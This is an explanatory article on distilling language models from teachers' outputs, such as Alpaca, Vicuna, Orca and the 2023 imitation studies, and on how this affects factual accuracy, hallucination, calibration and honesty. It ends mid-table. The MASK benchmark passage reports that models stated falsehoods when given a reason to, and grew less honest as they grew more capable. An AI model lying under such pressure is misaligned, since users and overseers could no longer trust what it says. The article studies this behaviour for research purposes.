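# Training language models on other models' outputs: effects on truthfulness and capabilities

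## What it means to train one model on another's outputs

People used to write nearly all the text that language models learn from. Developers now often train a model on text that another model wrote, or have another model grade what their own model writes. The teacher is the model whose outputs or judgements are used as training data, and the student is the model being trained. The teacher is usually the stronger of the two, but not always, and a model can even be its own teacher. Developers use this method mainly to save money. Building a leading model takes enormous amounts of computation and human labour, while another developer can collect many thousands of that model's answers for very little money.

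Some researchers think that training a student model on a teacher model's outputs gives it the teacher's style and, as the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), a habit of making up facts it does not know. Others think this training passes on real ability for a small fraction of what the teacher cost to build.

### How a model learns from text

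A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining runs the model over a vast collection of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. For a text of $N$ tokens, the quantity that training reduces is the next-token loss:

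$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. The loss is the sum, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A token assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6.

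Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Goldberg notes that a base model given a question may answer it or may produce a string of further questions, since both occur in ordinary text. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it normally sums over only the answer tokens.

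Suppose an example answer reads "She was born in Turin in 1931". The words "was born in" are easy to predict, so they add almost nothing to the loss. Most of the loss comes from "Turin" and "1931", and training raises the probability of those two tokens whether or not the student had any earlier basis for them. A fact that appears in the training data but that the student could not produce beforehand is called an unknown fact. The loss formula has no term for whether the answer is true or who wrote it, so a developer can replace a person's answers with a teacher's without changing anything else.

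Pretraining can also train a model on other models' outputs, because collections of web text now include a good deal of model-written material. If each generation of models learns from the outputs of the last, this can cause model collapse, in which the models first lose rare content and then decline in quality.

### Four ways to use a teacher

In the simplest method, the developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains the student on them with supervised fine-tuning. The saved text may include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that some models write before a final answer. It doesn't include the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible answers. If the teacher gave 1931 a probability of 40% and 1932 a probability of 35%, and answered "1931", the student sees only "1931".

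Matching probabilities keeps that information, and the idea is older than chatbots. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to reproduce the full set of probabilities that a large one assigned to the possible answers. For a language model the loss at each position becomes

$$-\sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(v)$$

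where $v$ runs over every possible next token. Copying text is the special case in which the teacher's probability is 1 for the token it wrote and 0 for all others.

Hinton and colleagues called the teacher's probabilities "soft targets". Their value lies in the wrong answers. A picture of a handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 gets the reverse, and those tiny numbers record which 2s look like which other digits. Because such small numbers hardly affect the loss, the researchers flattened the distribution first. A network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities by

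$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it brings the unlikely options up to a level at which the student can learn from them.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20. Part of that gain may have come from the soft targets reducing overfitting, since the smaller network had no other protection against it. Reduced overfitting explains a second experiment less well. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, and after they corrected its general bias against the missing digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise 3s from the probabilities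 that the large network assigned to 3 on images of other digits.

Distillation means training a student model to match a teacher model, using either the teacher's text alone or its probabilities. In both cases the student usually trains on text it did not write, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*).

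The teacher can also supply a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training pushes it towards those that score well. Scores or preferences that come from a model instead of a person are called AI feedback. A reward carries little information, because one number for a whole answer doesn't show which parts were good, but the student never has to imitate anyone's wording.

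| Method | Who writes the training text | What the teacher supplies | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying text | Usually the teacher | Answers | Text is enough |
| Matching probabilities | The teacher, or an existing dataset | A probability for every possible next token | Its probabilities |
| On-policy distillation | The student | A score for each token the student wrote | Normally its probabilities on the student's text |
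| AI feedback | The student | A score or preference for each answer | Text is enough |

The last column matters most when the teacher belongs to someone else. Companies keep their leading models behind an interface that, as *SODA* (2026) notes, gives outside developers only text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same constraint, with the teacher's token probabilities, internal states and parameters all unavailable. One partial workaround is to train another model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and use its judgments as feedback. *SODA* uses a method that needs less computation, pairing the student's own answers with the teacher's and training the student to prefer the teacher's. Still, outsiders who want to train on a closed model are mostly limited to copying its text or asking it to grade the student's answers.

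### Accuracy, hallucination, calibration and honesty

"Truthful" covers at least four properties that can change independently, so whether training on another model's outputs makes a student model less truthful depends on which property is meant.

Factual accuracy is the share of factual questions a model answers correctly. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that pretraining tends to produce hallucinations even when the training text contains no errors, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid such errors by abstention, which means declining to answer.

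A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that three quarters of the answers it gives a 75% probability are correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that the next-token loss favours a basic form of calibration, because a base model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could reduce its loss by rescaling them. Later training has no built-in correction of this kind.

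Honesty is the hardest of the four to define. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system truthful if what it says is true and honest if it believes what it says. Kadavath and colleagues use honesty as an umbrella term that includes truthfulness and calibration. A narrower definition is more useful for judging the effects of copying. Under it, an honest model says what its own knowledge supports, which includes saying when it does not know.

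*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. Ren and colleagues put each model in a situation that gave it a reason to state a falsehood, then asked it neutral questions about the same fact to establish what it consistently held to be true. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). However, the test largely leaves out guesses. When a model's neutral answers were inconsistent, Ren and colleagues recorded it as having no belief rather than as lying. A student model that invents a different birth date each time would mostly be recorded this way.

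The measures can diverge. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but on the remaining 40, one abstains and the other guesses wrong.

| | Abstaining model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 0 | 40 |
| Abstained | 40 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all that were not correct) | 0% | 100% |
| Net score (correct minus wrong, per 100 questions) | 60 | 20 |

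The hallucination rate and net score follow the definitions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis. Suppose further training teaches the abstaining model to answer every question, and 4 of its 40 new guesses are right. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, but it now makes 36 false statements, up from none.

The table doesn't show how confident each model says it is, so it can't be used to judge calibration. The guessing model would be badly calibrated if it claimed 95% confidence in every answer and perfectly calibrated if it claimed 60%, because 60 of its 100 answers are right. But claiming 60% every time wouldn't help a user find the 40 wrong answers. The table also doesn't show whether the abstaining model is honest, because it might know some of the answers it withholds.

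Real models differ in much the same way. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from OpenAI, compares two OpenAI models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, ranks higher on accuracy alone. It answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%.

### What the tests measure

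That comparison used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Each question has a single answer that should not change over time, and a grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test can therefore separate ignorance from error if all three numbers are reported. Wei and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got wrong, so the test measures recall of obscure facts. They leave open whether accuracy in short answers predicts accuracy in long ones.

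The questions in SimpleQA are also an odd sample. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. For *SimpleQA Verified*, they removed near-duplicates, corrected or discarded bad answers, and cut the set to 1,000 questions. Even on the cleaned version, accuracy depends on how willing a model is to guess. The research group Epoch AI found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI began telling models to guess in August 2026 and retired the old scores. The new scores measure recall more fairly but give almost no information about when models decline to answer.

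Older studies rely on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* as a reading comprehension test, using 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts and accompanying documents. Researchers later dropped the documents and used the questions to test what a model can recall unaided. Natural Questions consists of real Google search queries. Wei and colleagues judged both too easy for the leading models of 2024, but the datasets can still show whether training has damaged a small student model's recall.

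*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, using 817 questions such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest models of the time generally did worst, apparently because they had learned human superstitions more thoroughly. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to everything would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness separately. Many later users ran a multiple-choice version instead. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules could reach 79.6% on this version with the question hidden. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* acknowledges that showing all the options at once lets a model pick the odd one out, and offers a replacement. Studies of copying face a further difficulty, because a student could learn from its teacher's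 answers to reject common myths without becoming more careful about ordinary facts.

For capability, the usual tests are mathematics problems (MATH, and the AIME school competition), programming tasks (LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench) and hard multiple-choice questions across academic subjects (MMLU-Pro, GPQA). These tests are objective because they check a final answer or run the code, but nearly all of them give no credit for answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this in nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed. Under this scoring, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

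High capability scores are therefore weak evidence of factual reliability. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a composite of capability tests and poorly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it readily abstains.

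## The chatbots trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but kept its parameters and training data private. Three months later Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. University groups now had a capable base model, but they couldn't afford to pay people to write tens of thousands of example answers, so they used answers from OpenAI's models instead. Within weeks, some reported spending a few hundred dollars to build chatbots that performed close to OpenAI's.

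### Self-Instruct, Alpaca and Vicuna

These groups started from a method in which a model writes its own training data, without a stronger teacher. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3, an OpenAI base model. They wrote an initial pool of 175 tasks by hand, each with one example answer. At every step they showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool, prompted it for new ones and then had it answer them. They filtered out instructions that closely resembled existing ones and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the about 52,000 that remained. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, its score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, compared with 40.8 for an OpenAI model fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

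One of the researchers checked 200 training examples and judged only 58% of the answers correct and acceptable. The training still helped, because GPT-3 had usually responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text that ran on without stopping. It could hardly have learned new facts from its own output, so it must mostly have learned how to respond to an instruction. When Wang and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from text-davinci-003, a later and stronger OpenAI model, human ratings improved by a further 10%.

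At Stanford, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* using the Self-Instruct method with a stronger teacher, text-davinci-003. They collected 52,000 examples from the teacher for less than $500 and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them for less than $100. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers, five student authors preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca seemed to hallucinate often, even compared with its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974.

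LMSYS, a group of university researchers, trained *Vicuna* (2023) on about 70,000 real conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. LMSYS announced that it had more than "90%*" of ChatGPT's quality, and a note for the asterisk called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 had scored the answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 638 against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. But this ratio doesn't measure how much of ChatGPT's ability Vicuna had. In a separate comparison, LLaMA without any fine-tuning scored 513 to Vicuna's 694. By the same arithmetic it had 74% of Vicuna's quality, although it often failed to follow instructions at all.

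Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley reported similar success with Koala, a model that cost less than $100 to train. Raters judged it at least equal to ChatGPT in over half of cases, and the researchers suggested that small models could capture much of the performance of large ones. They also noticed that Koala stated falsehoods in a highly confident tone, and suspected that small models might pick up the confident style of large ones before reaching the same accuracy.

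### Testing the copies

The seven-person *Koala* team and one new colleague then tested that suspicion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in May 2023. They compared two ways of copying ChatGPT. In broad imitation, the developer tries to copy everything ChatGPT does. For this they gathered about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 examples from the chat platform Discord. In targeted imitation, the developer copies one skill. For this they had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions with short answers in the style of Natural Questions, and summarise 200,000 passages.

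The student models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. The amount of imitation data ranged from 300,000 to 150 million tokens.

About 70 crowd workers compared the students trained on broad data with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. Three workers judged each pair of unlabelled answers, each choosing the better one or calling a tie. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. More training data barely changed the ratings, but a larger student improved them.

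The broad data did not help on tests with known answers. Gudibande and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat or fell on Natural Questions, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), on grade-school mathematics and on programming, however much data they added. The targeted data had a very different effect:

| Model | Training data | Natural Questions (% correct) | News summaries (word overlap) |
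|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| | Targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| | Targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | | 31 | 39.9 |

On Natural Questions, the larger LLaMA lost 5 points after training on the broad data but gained 7 with the targeted data, enough to close most of its 11-point gap to ChatGPT. The results on summaries give weaker support to the negative conclusion, because broad data raised the smaller LLaMA's score by 6.6 points, almost as much as the targeted data did.

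Training on the broad data had a large and consistent effect on the students' style. Gudibande and colleagues compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. To estimate how high the similarity scores could go, they also compared pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
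|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Words shared with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Tone changed fastest. After 20 million tokens the student already sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, while its use of lists was still well short.

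The students also wrote less toxic text as the amount of broad data increased, because they learned to refuse questionable requests as ChatGPT does. OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT to do this, and models that imitate its answers pick up the behaviour with little extra work. The request is enough to determine whether a student should refuse, but whether it should admit ignorance depends on which facts the student has learned, and ChatGPT's answers contain no information about that.

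One example shows good style combined with bad content. The question was how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. ChatGPT gave an overview, three numbered points and a summary, and most of it was correct. For instance, it explained that a second network, the critic, makes learning less erratic by estimating how good a situation is. The student's answer had the same layout with four points, but it stated that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE uses none. It also stated that actor-critic methods learn "the policy and actor simultaneously", although the policy and the actor are the same thing. Gudibande and colleagues judged the answer completely inaccurate.

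### Why the raters missed the errors

A reader had to know some reinforcement learning, or spend time looking it up, to spot those mistakes. The crowd workers were not specialists, and Gudibande and colleagues had removed programming prompts because the workers couldn't reliably check the answers. This was sensible, but it also removed questions on which an expert might have spotted a wrong answer most easily.

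Confident wording probably added to the effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that when researchers varied how assertive answers were, people preferred the more assertive ones, and the assertiveness skewed their judgements of errors. It also reports that people's overall preferences gave too little weight to factual accuracy. Training that makes a model sound more authoritative can therefore raise its ratings without making it more accurate.

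GPT-4's ratings of the students followed the same pattern as the crowd's, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a later paper by the Vicuna team, found that GPT-4 often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading, even when told to solve the problem first. When the researchers had it write a solution separately and then gave it that solution as a reference, its failure rate fell from 70% to 15%. In the same study, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. This agreement is useful, but it can't rule out a bias that people and GPT-4 share.

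In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a dozen datasets and found that GPT-4's ratings and test scores could rank the resulting models in opposite orders. In comparisons with text-davinci-003, GPT-4 preferred the student trained on GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions 63% of the time, and the student trained on a mixture of human-written datasets 35% of the time. Yet the second student solved 38.5% of the grade-school mathematics problems, while the first solved 16.5%. GPT-4's preferences correlated strongly with the number of different tokens in an answer, so they favoured long and varied answers.

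### How far the conclusion holds

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the student models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its content. In their view, a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use what it already has. Citing Schulman, Gao and Goldberg, they added that fine-tuning a model on knowledge it lacks may teach it to guess.

They also acknowledged several limits. The imitation data were roughly a thousandth the size of the pretraining data, and their student models were small. They used only supervised fine-tuning, though they could also have had ChatGPT grade the students' answers. ChatGPT might also have seen some of the test questions in training, which would exaggerate its lead.

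The fall on Natural Questions is also hard to interpret, because the test prompt demanded one or two words and the scoring required an exact match. Answers in the ShareGPT conversations were much longer, averaging about 358 tokens in the version used for *How Far Can Camels Go?*. A student model that produced the right answer but put it in a full sentence could lose the point. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the falls to this kind of mismatch between training and test.

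The targeted data, by contrast, resembled the test. ChatGPT wrote its questions from examples in the Natural Questions validation set, and the answers were a few words long. Just 6,000 questions could have covered only a small part of the facts tested, so much of the 7-point gain probably came from better use of facts LLaMA already had. This supports the view that fine-tuning extracts knowledge, but it also means that neither the gain nor the fall cleanly measures how much the student knows.

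Other researchers got better results from broad data. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, the Vicuna team compared versions of LLaMA trained on different amounts of ShareGPT:

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU (% correct) | TruthfulQA | GPT-4's rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | None added | 35.2 | 0.22 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 0.32 | 5.95 |
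| Vicuna, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 0.32 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | None added | 47.0 | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna, all conversations | 370 million | 52.1 | 0.35 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | | 70.0 | | 7.94 |

After training on 3,000 conversations, the smaller Vicuna got nearly the same rating from GPT-4 as it did after training on the full dataset. But its MMLU score rose by only 2 points, compared with 12 for the full dataset. The table supports the claim that student models learn style first, but contradicts the claim that broad imitation leaves test scores unchanged. Both groups gave the models five example questions before the MMLU test, so that doesn't explain the conflict. The Vicuna team used more than twice as much data, and training settings may also have differed, but neither study establishes the cause. Even so, the larger Vicuna closed only 5 points of the 23-point gap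 between LLaMA and GPT-3.5.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* also found gains from training on ShareGPT. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 42.3% to 49.3% on MMLU, from 14.5% to 27.0% on grade-school mathematics and from 28.6% to 34.1% on programming. Some of the MMLU gain may reflect familiarity with answering questions, since this version of the test gave no examples. The model's score fell from 43.2 to 30.5 on TyDiQA, a set of questions in 11 languages. The test supplied a passage containing the answer, so the fall was not a loss of facts. Open Assistant, a dataset written by people, also lowered the score, to 33.4, so the problem was not specific to model-written text. Longer answers or a shift towards English might explain both falls.

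### Why style is easier to learn than facts

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, tested whether fine-tuning is inherently better at teaching style than facts. They first reproduced the familiar contrast between the two. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in one of ten tones, such as sarcastic or formal, and another model matched the answers to the right tones 96% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training data ended, and it answered only 11% of the questions about them correctly.

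Those two tasks differ in several ways, so Zhao and colleagues varied the differences separately in nearly 4,000 experiments. One difference was the amount to learn, since choosing among ten tones takes only a few bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the researchers increased the training data in proportion. The tasks also differed in format, and models trained on questions and answers recalled far more than models trained on articles, even when the test was to fill a gap in an article. Numbers were harder to learn than categories, but facts about a character the model was to play were not significantly easier than facts about the outside world.

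Zhao and colleagues therefore reject a basic divide between style and knowledge. Their results suggest a simpler reason for what happened to the copies of ChatGPT. Nearly every answer in the 20 million tokens of training data has the same tone and layout, but a particular fact may appear only once. Targeted imitation works better because it repeats one skill many times in the form the test will use.

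The style may also cause some of the errors, because a student that has learned to write four numbered points will tend to write four even when it has fewer true points to make. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that a light form of fine-tuning mainly changed how answers began and which stylistic words they used, and that most of the content still came from pretraining. Copying the style did no harm when the model had learned the subject well in pretraining. When it had not, it sometimes gave the facts it had learned and then made up more to fill out the answer.

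Newer models depend on form in a similar way. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) found that seven instruction-tuned models gave answers that were 14% to 48% less comprehensive when told to avoid something trivial, such as a common token. A two-pass procedure recovered the missing content, so the models still had the knowledge but could not readily use it unless they could answer in their usual way.

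### Orca's reply

In June 2023 Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft challenged the idea that imitation could teach only style. In *Orca* (2023), they argued that earlier copies had learned from too few answers, and that those answers left out the reasoning. They collected about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, in total about sixty times as many as Gudibande and colleagues had used for broad imitation. They also prompted both models to explain their answers, for example by thinking step by step. An explanation gives the student model a training signal on every intermediate step, while a bare answer gives one only on the result.

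Orca's developers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which was also Vicuna's base model, on these answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored about 50% with no examples in the prompt. ChatGPT scored 49%, Vicuna 23% and GPT-4 67%. On AGIEval, which uses questions from university entrance and professional exams, Orca scored 42%, ChatGPT 47% and Vicuna 29%.

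A change of tone can't easily explain such a large gain on reasoning problems, but the comparison with Vicuna probably exaggerates the gain. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, with three worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA scored 39% on BIG-Bench Hard without fine-tuning and 40% after training on ShareGPT. The two versions of the test are not directly comparable, but these scores suggest that Vicuna's 23% partly reflected difficulty answering without worked examples.

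Orca's training questions also came from FLAN, a large collection of academic language tasks, which resemble the tests more than ordinary conversations do. In that respect, Orca's training was closer to targeted imitation on a huge scale. Because the researchers changed the number of answers, the explanations, the teacher and the questions all at once, the comparison with Vicuna can't show how much each contributed. Most of the reasoning problems supply the information needed to solve them, so the results are weak evidence about whether Orca could recall more facts.

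### What later work changed

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues called imitation "a false promise" in the 2023 preprint of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They softened this verdict in the conference version, which describes imitation as useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs, but finds that it falls short in many other ways.

Gudibande and colleagues' advice to build better base models has held up well. *How Far Can Camels Go?* compared four base models of about 7 billion parameters, each trained on the same mixture of human and GPT answers. Average scores ranged from 22 for OPT, pretrained on 180 billion tokens, to 46 for LLaMA 2, pretrained on 2 trillion. But a better base model also makes a teacher's answers more useful, so developers don't have to choose between improving the base model and training on those answers. Gudibande and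 colleagues also argued that a company whose base model is as good as a rival's can easily copy the rival's assistant.

The distinction between broad and targeted imitation has also held up, and it applies to data written by people too. In the same study, no single dataset was best at everything. Training LLaMA on worked solutions written by people raised its mathematics score from 14.5% to 40.0%, while training it on ShareGPT raised the score to 27.0%.

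Some practitioners still describe imitation much as the 2023 study did. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, argues that imitation teaches the form of a task and can at best make a model as good as its demonstrator. The 2023 conclusion still largely holds for style and obscure facts, but it was wrong as a general limit on problem solving. Orca weakened the case for that limit within weeks, and student models trained on long reasoning traces later disproved it in mathematics and programming.

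## Fine-tuning on facts the student does not know

Gudibande and colleagues warned that training a student model to imitate ChatGPT might teach it to guess, but they based this warning on an argument and did not test it. The argument applies to any supervised fine-tuning, whoever wrote the answers. It matters most for imitation because a large teacher's answers contain many facts that a small student does not know, all stated in the same confident tone.

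### How imitation could teach guessing

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, credit the idea to several people, including Leo Gao in 2021 and John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg in 2023. In its most general form, it concerns any learner that imitates a better-informed demonstrator. Suppose someone who knows where a scientist was born writes "She was born in Turin". The learner sees the sentence but not the knowledge behind it. If $h$ is the hidden information and $x$ is what the demonstrator writes, a learner without access to $h$ can at best reproduce the overall distribution

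$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling a sentence from this distribution is equivalent to sampling a value of $h$ according to the probability the learner assigns to each value, then writing as if that value were known. The learner therefore names a plausible city as firmly as the demonstrator would, without indicating that the answer is a guess.

The same thing happens with requests for help. A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator. A learner that copies this habit will use a calculator too rarely if it is worse at arithmetic than the demonstrator, and too often if it is better.

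Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to chatbots in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads answers off the graph. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training on the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to report what it knows. But if the pretraining data never mentioned the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on its correct title, "Solo", teaches the model to answer without knowing. Schulman predicted that Alpaca-style training would have this effect, because it trains a small model on the answers of a model with a larger graph.

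Schulman thought that models can often tell whether they know the answer, at least to simple questions. Example answers can teach a model to write "I don't know", but they can't easily teach it when to do so, because whoever writes the examples doesn't know which facts the model has learned. His remedy was reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers.

Goldberg restricted the argument to questions that a model has to answer from memory. If the model lacks a fact, training on it may make the model memorise that one answer, which is harmless but of little use, or may teach it to answer even when it doesn't know. He then extended this to models trained to imitate OpenAI's. The student and teacher probably know different facts, so the student learns to make things up when only the teacher knew the answer. It may also learn to abstain on questions that it could have answered but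 the teacher couldn't.

The two errors can arise together. Suppose a teacher knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and says "I don't know" to the other 10. The student knows 60 of the 100 answers, including 5 that the teacher doesn't know.

| | Student knows the answer | Student does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher answers | 55 | 35 |
| Teacher says "I don't know" | 5 | 5 |

Only 60 of these examples, the group of 55 and the second group of 5, show the student what an honest model with the same knowledge would do. The group of 35 encourages the student to guess, and the first group of 5 encourages it to withhold what it knows.

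Suppose the student gets 100 new questions, again knows the answers to 60, and has learned to abstain on 10, as often as the teacher does. Even if it abstains only on questions it can't answer, it still guesses on 30. If one guess in ten is right, it gets 63 right and 27 wrong. An honest student would abstain on all 40 questions it can't answer, and so get 60 right and none wrong. If the copying student instead picks its 10 abstentions at random, it withholds about 6 answers it knows and guesses on about 36 questions.

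### Objections from Goldberg's readers

One reader replied to Goldberg that OpenAI's own results contradicted the argument. OpenAI had built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers written by people and then applying reinforcement learning. The reader cited a chart in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) showing that models with only supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both GPT-3 and the models that also underwent reinforcement learning. Another reader answered that the chart combined models of different sizes, and that the advantage over reinforcement learning was small and appeared only at the largest size.

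That reply doesn't address the comparison with GPT-3. A better response is that the chart measured a different kind of hallucination. OpenAI's contractors looked for made-up information in tasks such as summarising, where the prompt supplies the facts. On these tasks, the hallucination rate was 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. Goldberg had excluded such tasks from his argument and thought supervised training worked well for them. The InstructGPT results show that supervised fine-tuning doesn't make models hallucinate in general, but they don't show how it affects answers from memory.

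Another objection was that Schulman's picture treats the graph as fixed. Fine-tuning normally changes all of a model's parameters, so training on "Solo" might simply add the fact. The model would then have learned something true, and the training should not generalise to guessing. Whether this happens depends on how easily fine-tuning adds facts and how it affects the facts the model already has.

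### Slow learning, and damage to old facts

Gekhman and colleagues measured both. Their base model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and their questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection built from the Wikidata database. To test the model's knowledge, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded its top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They then used these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

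| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
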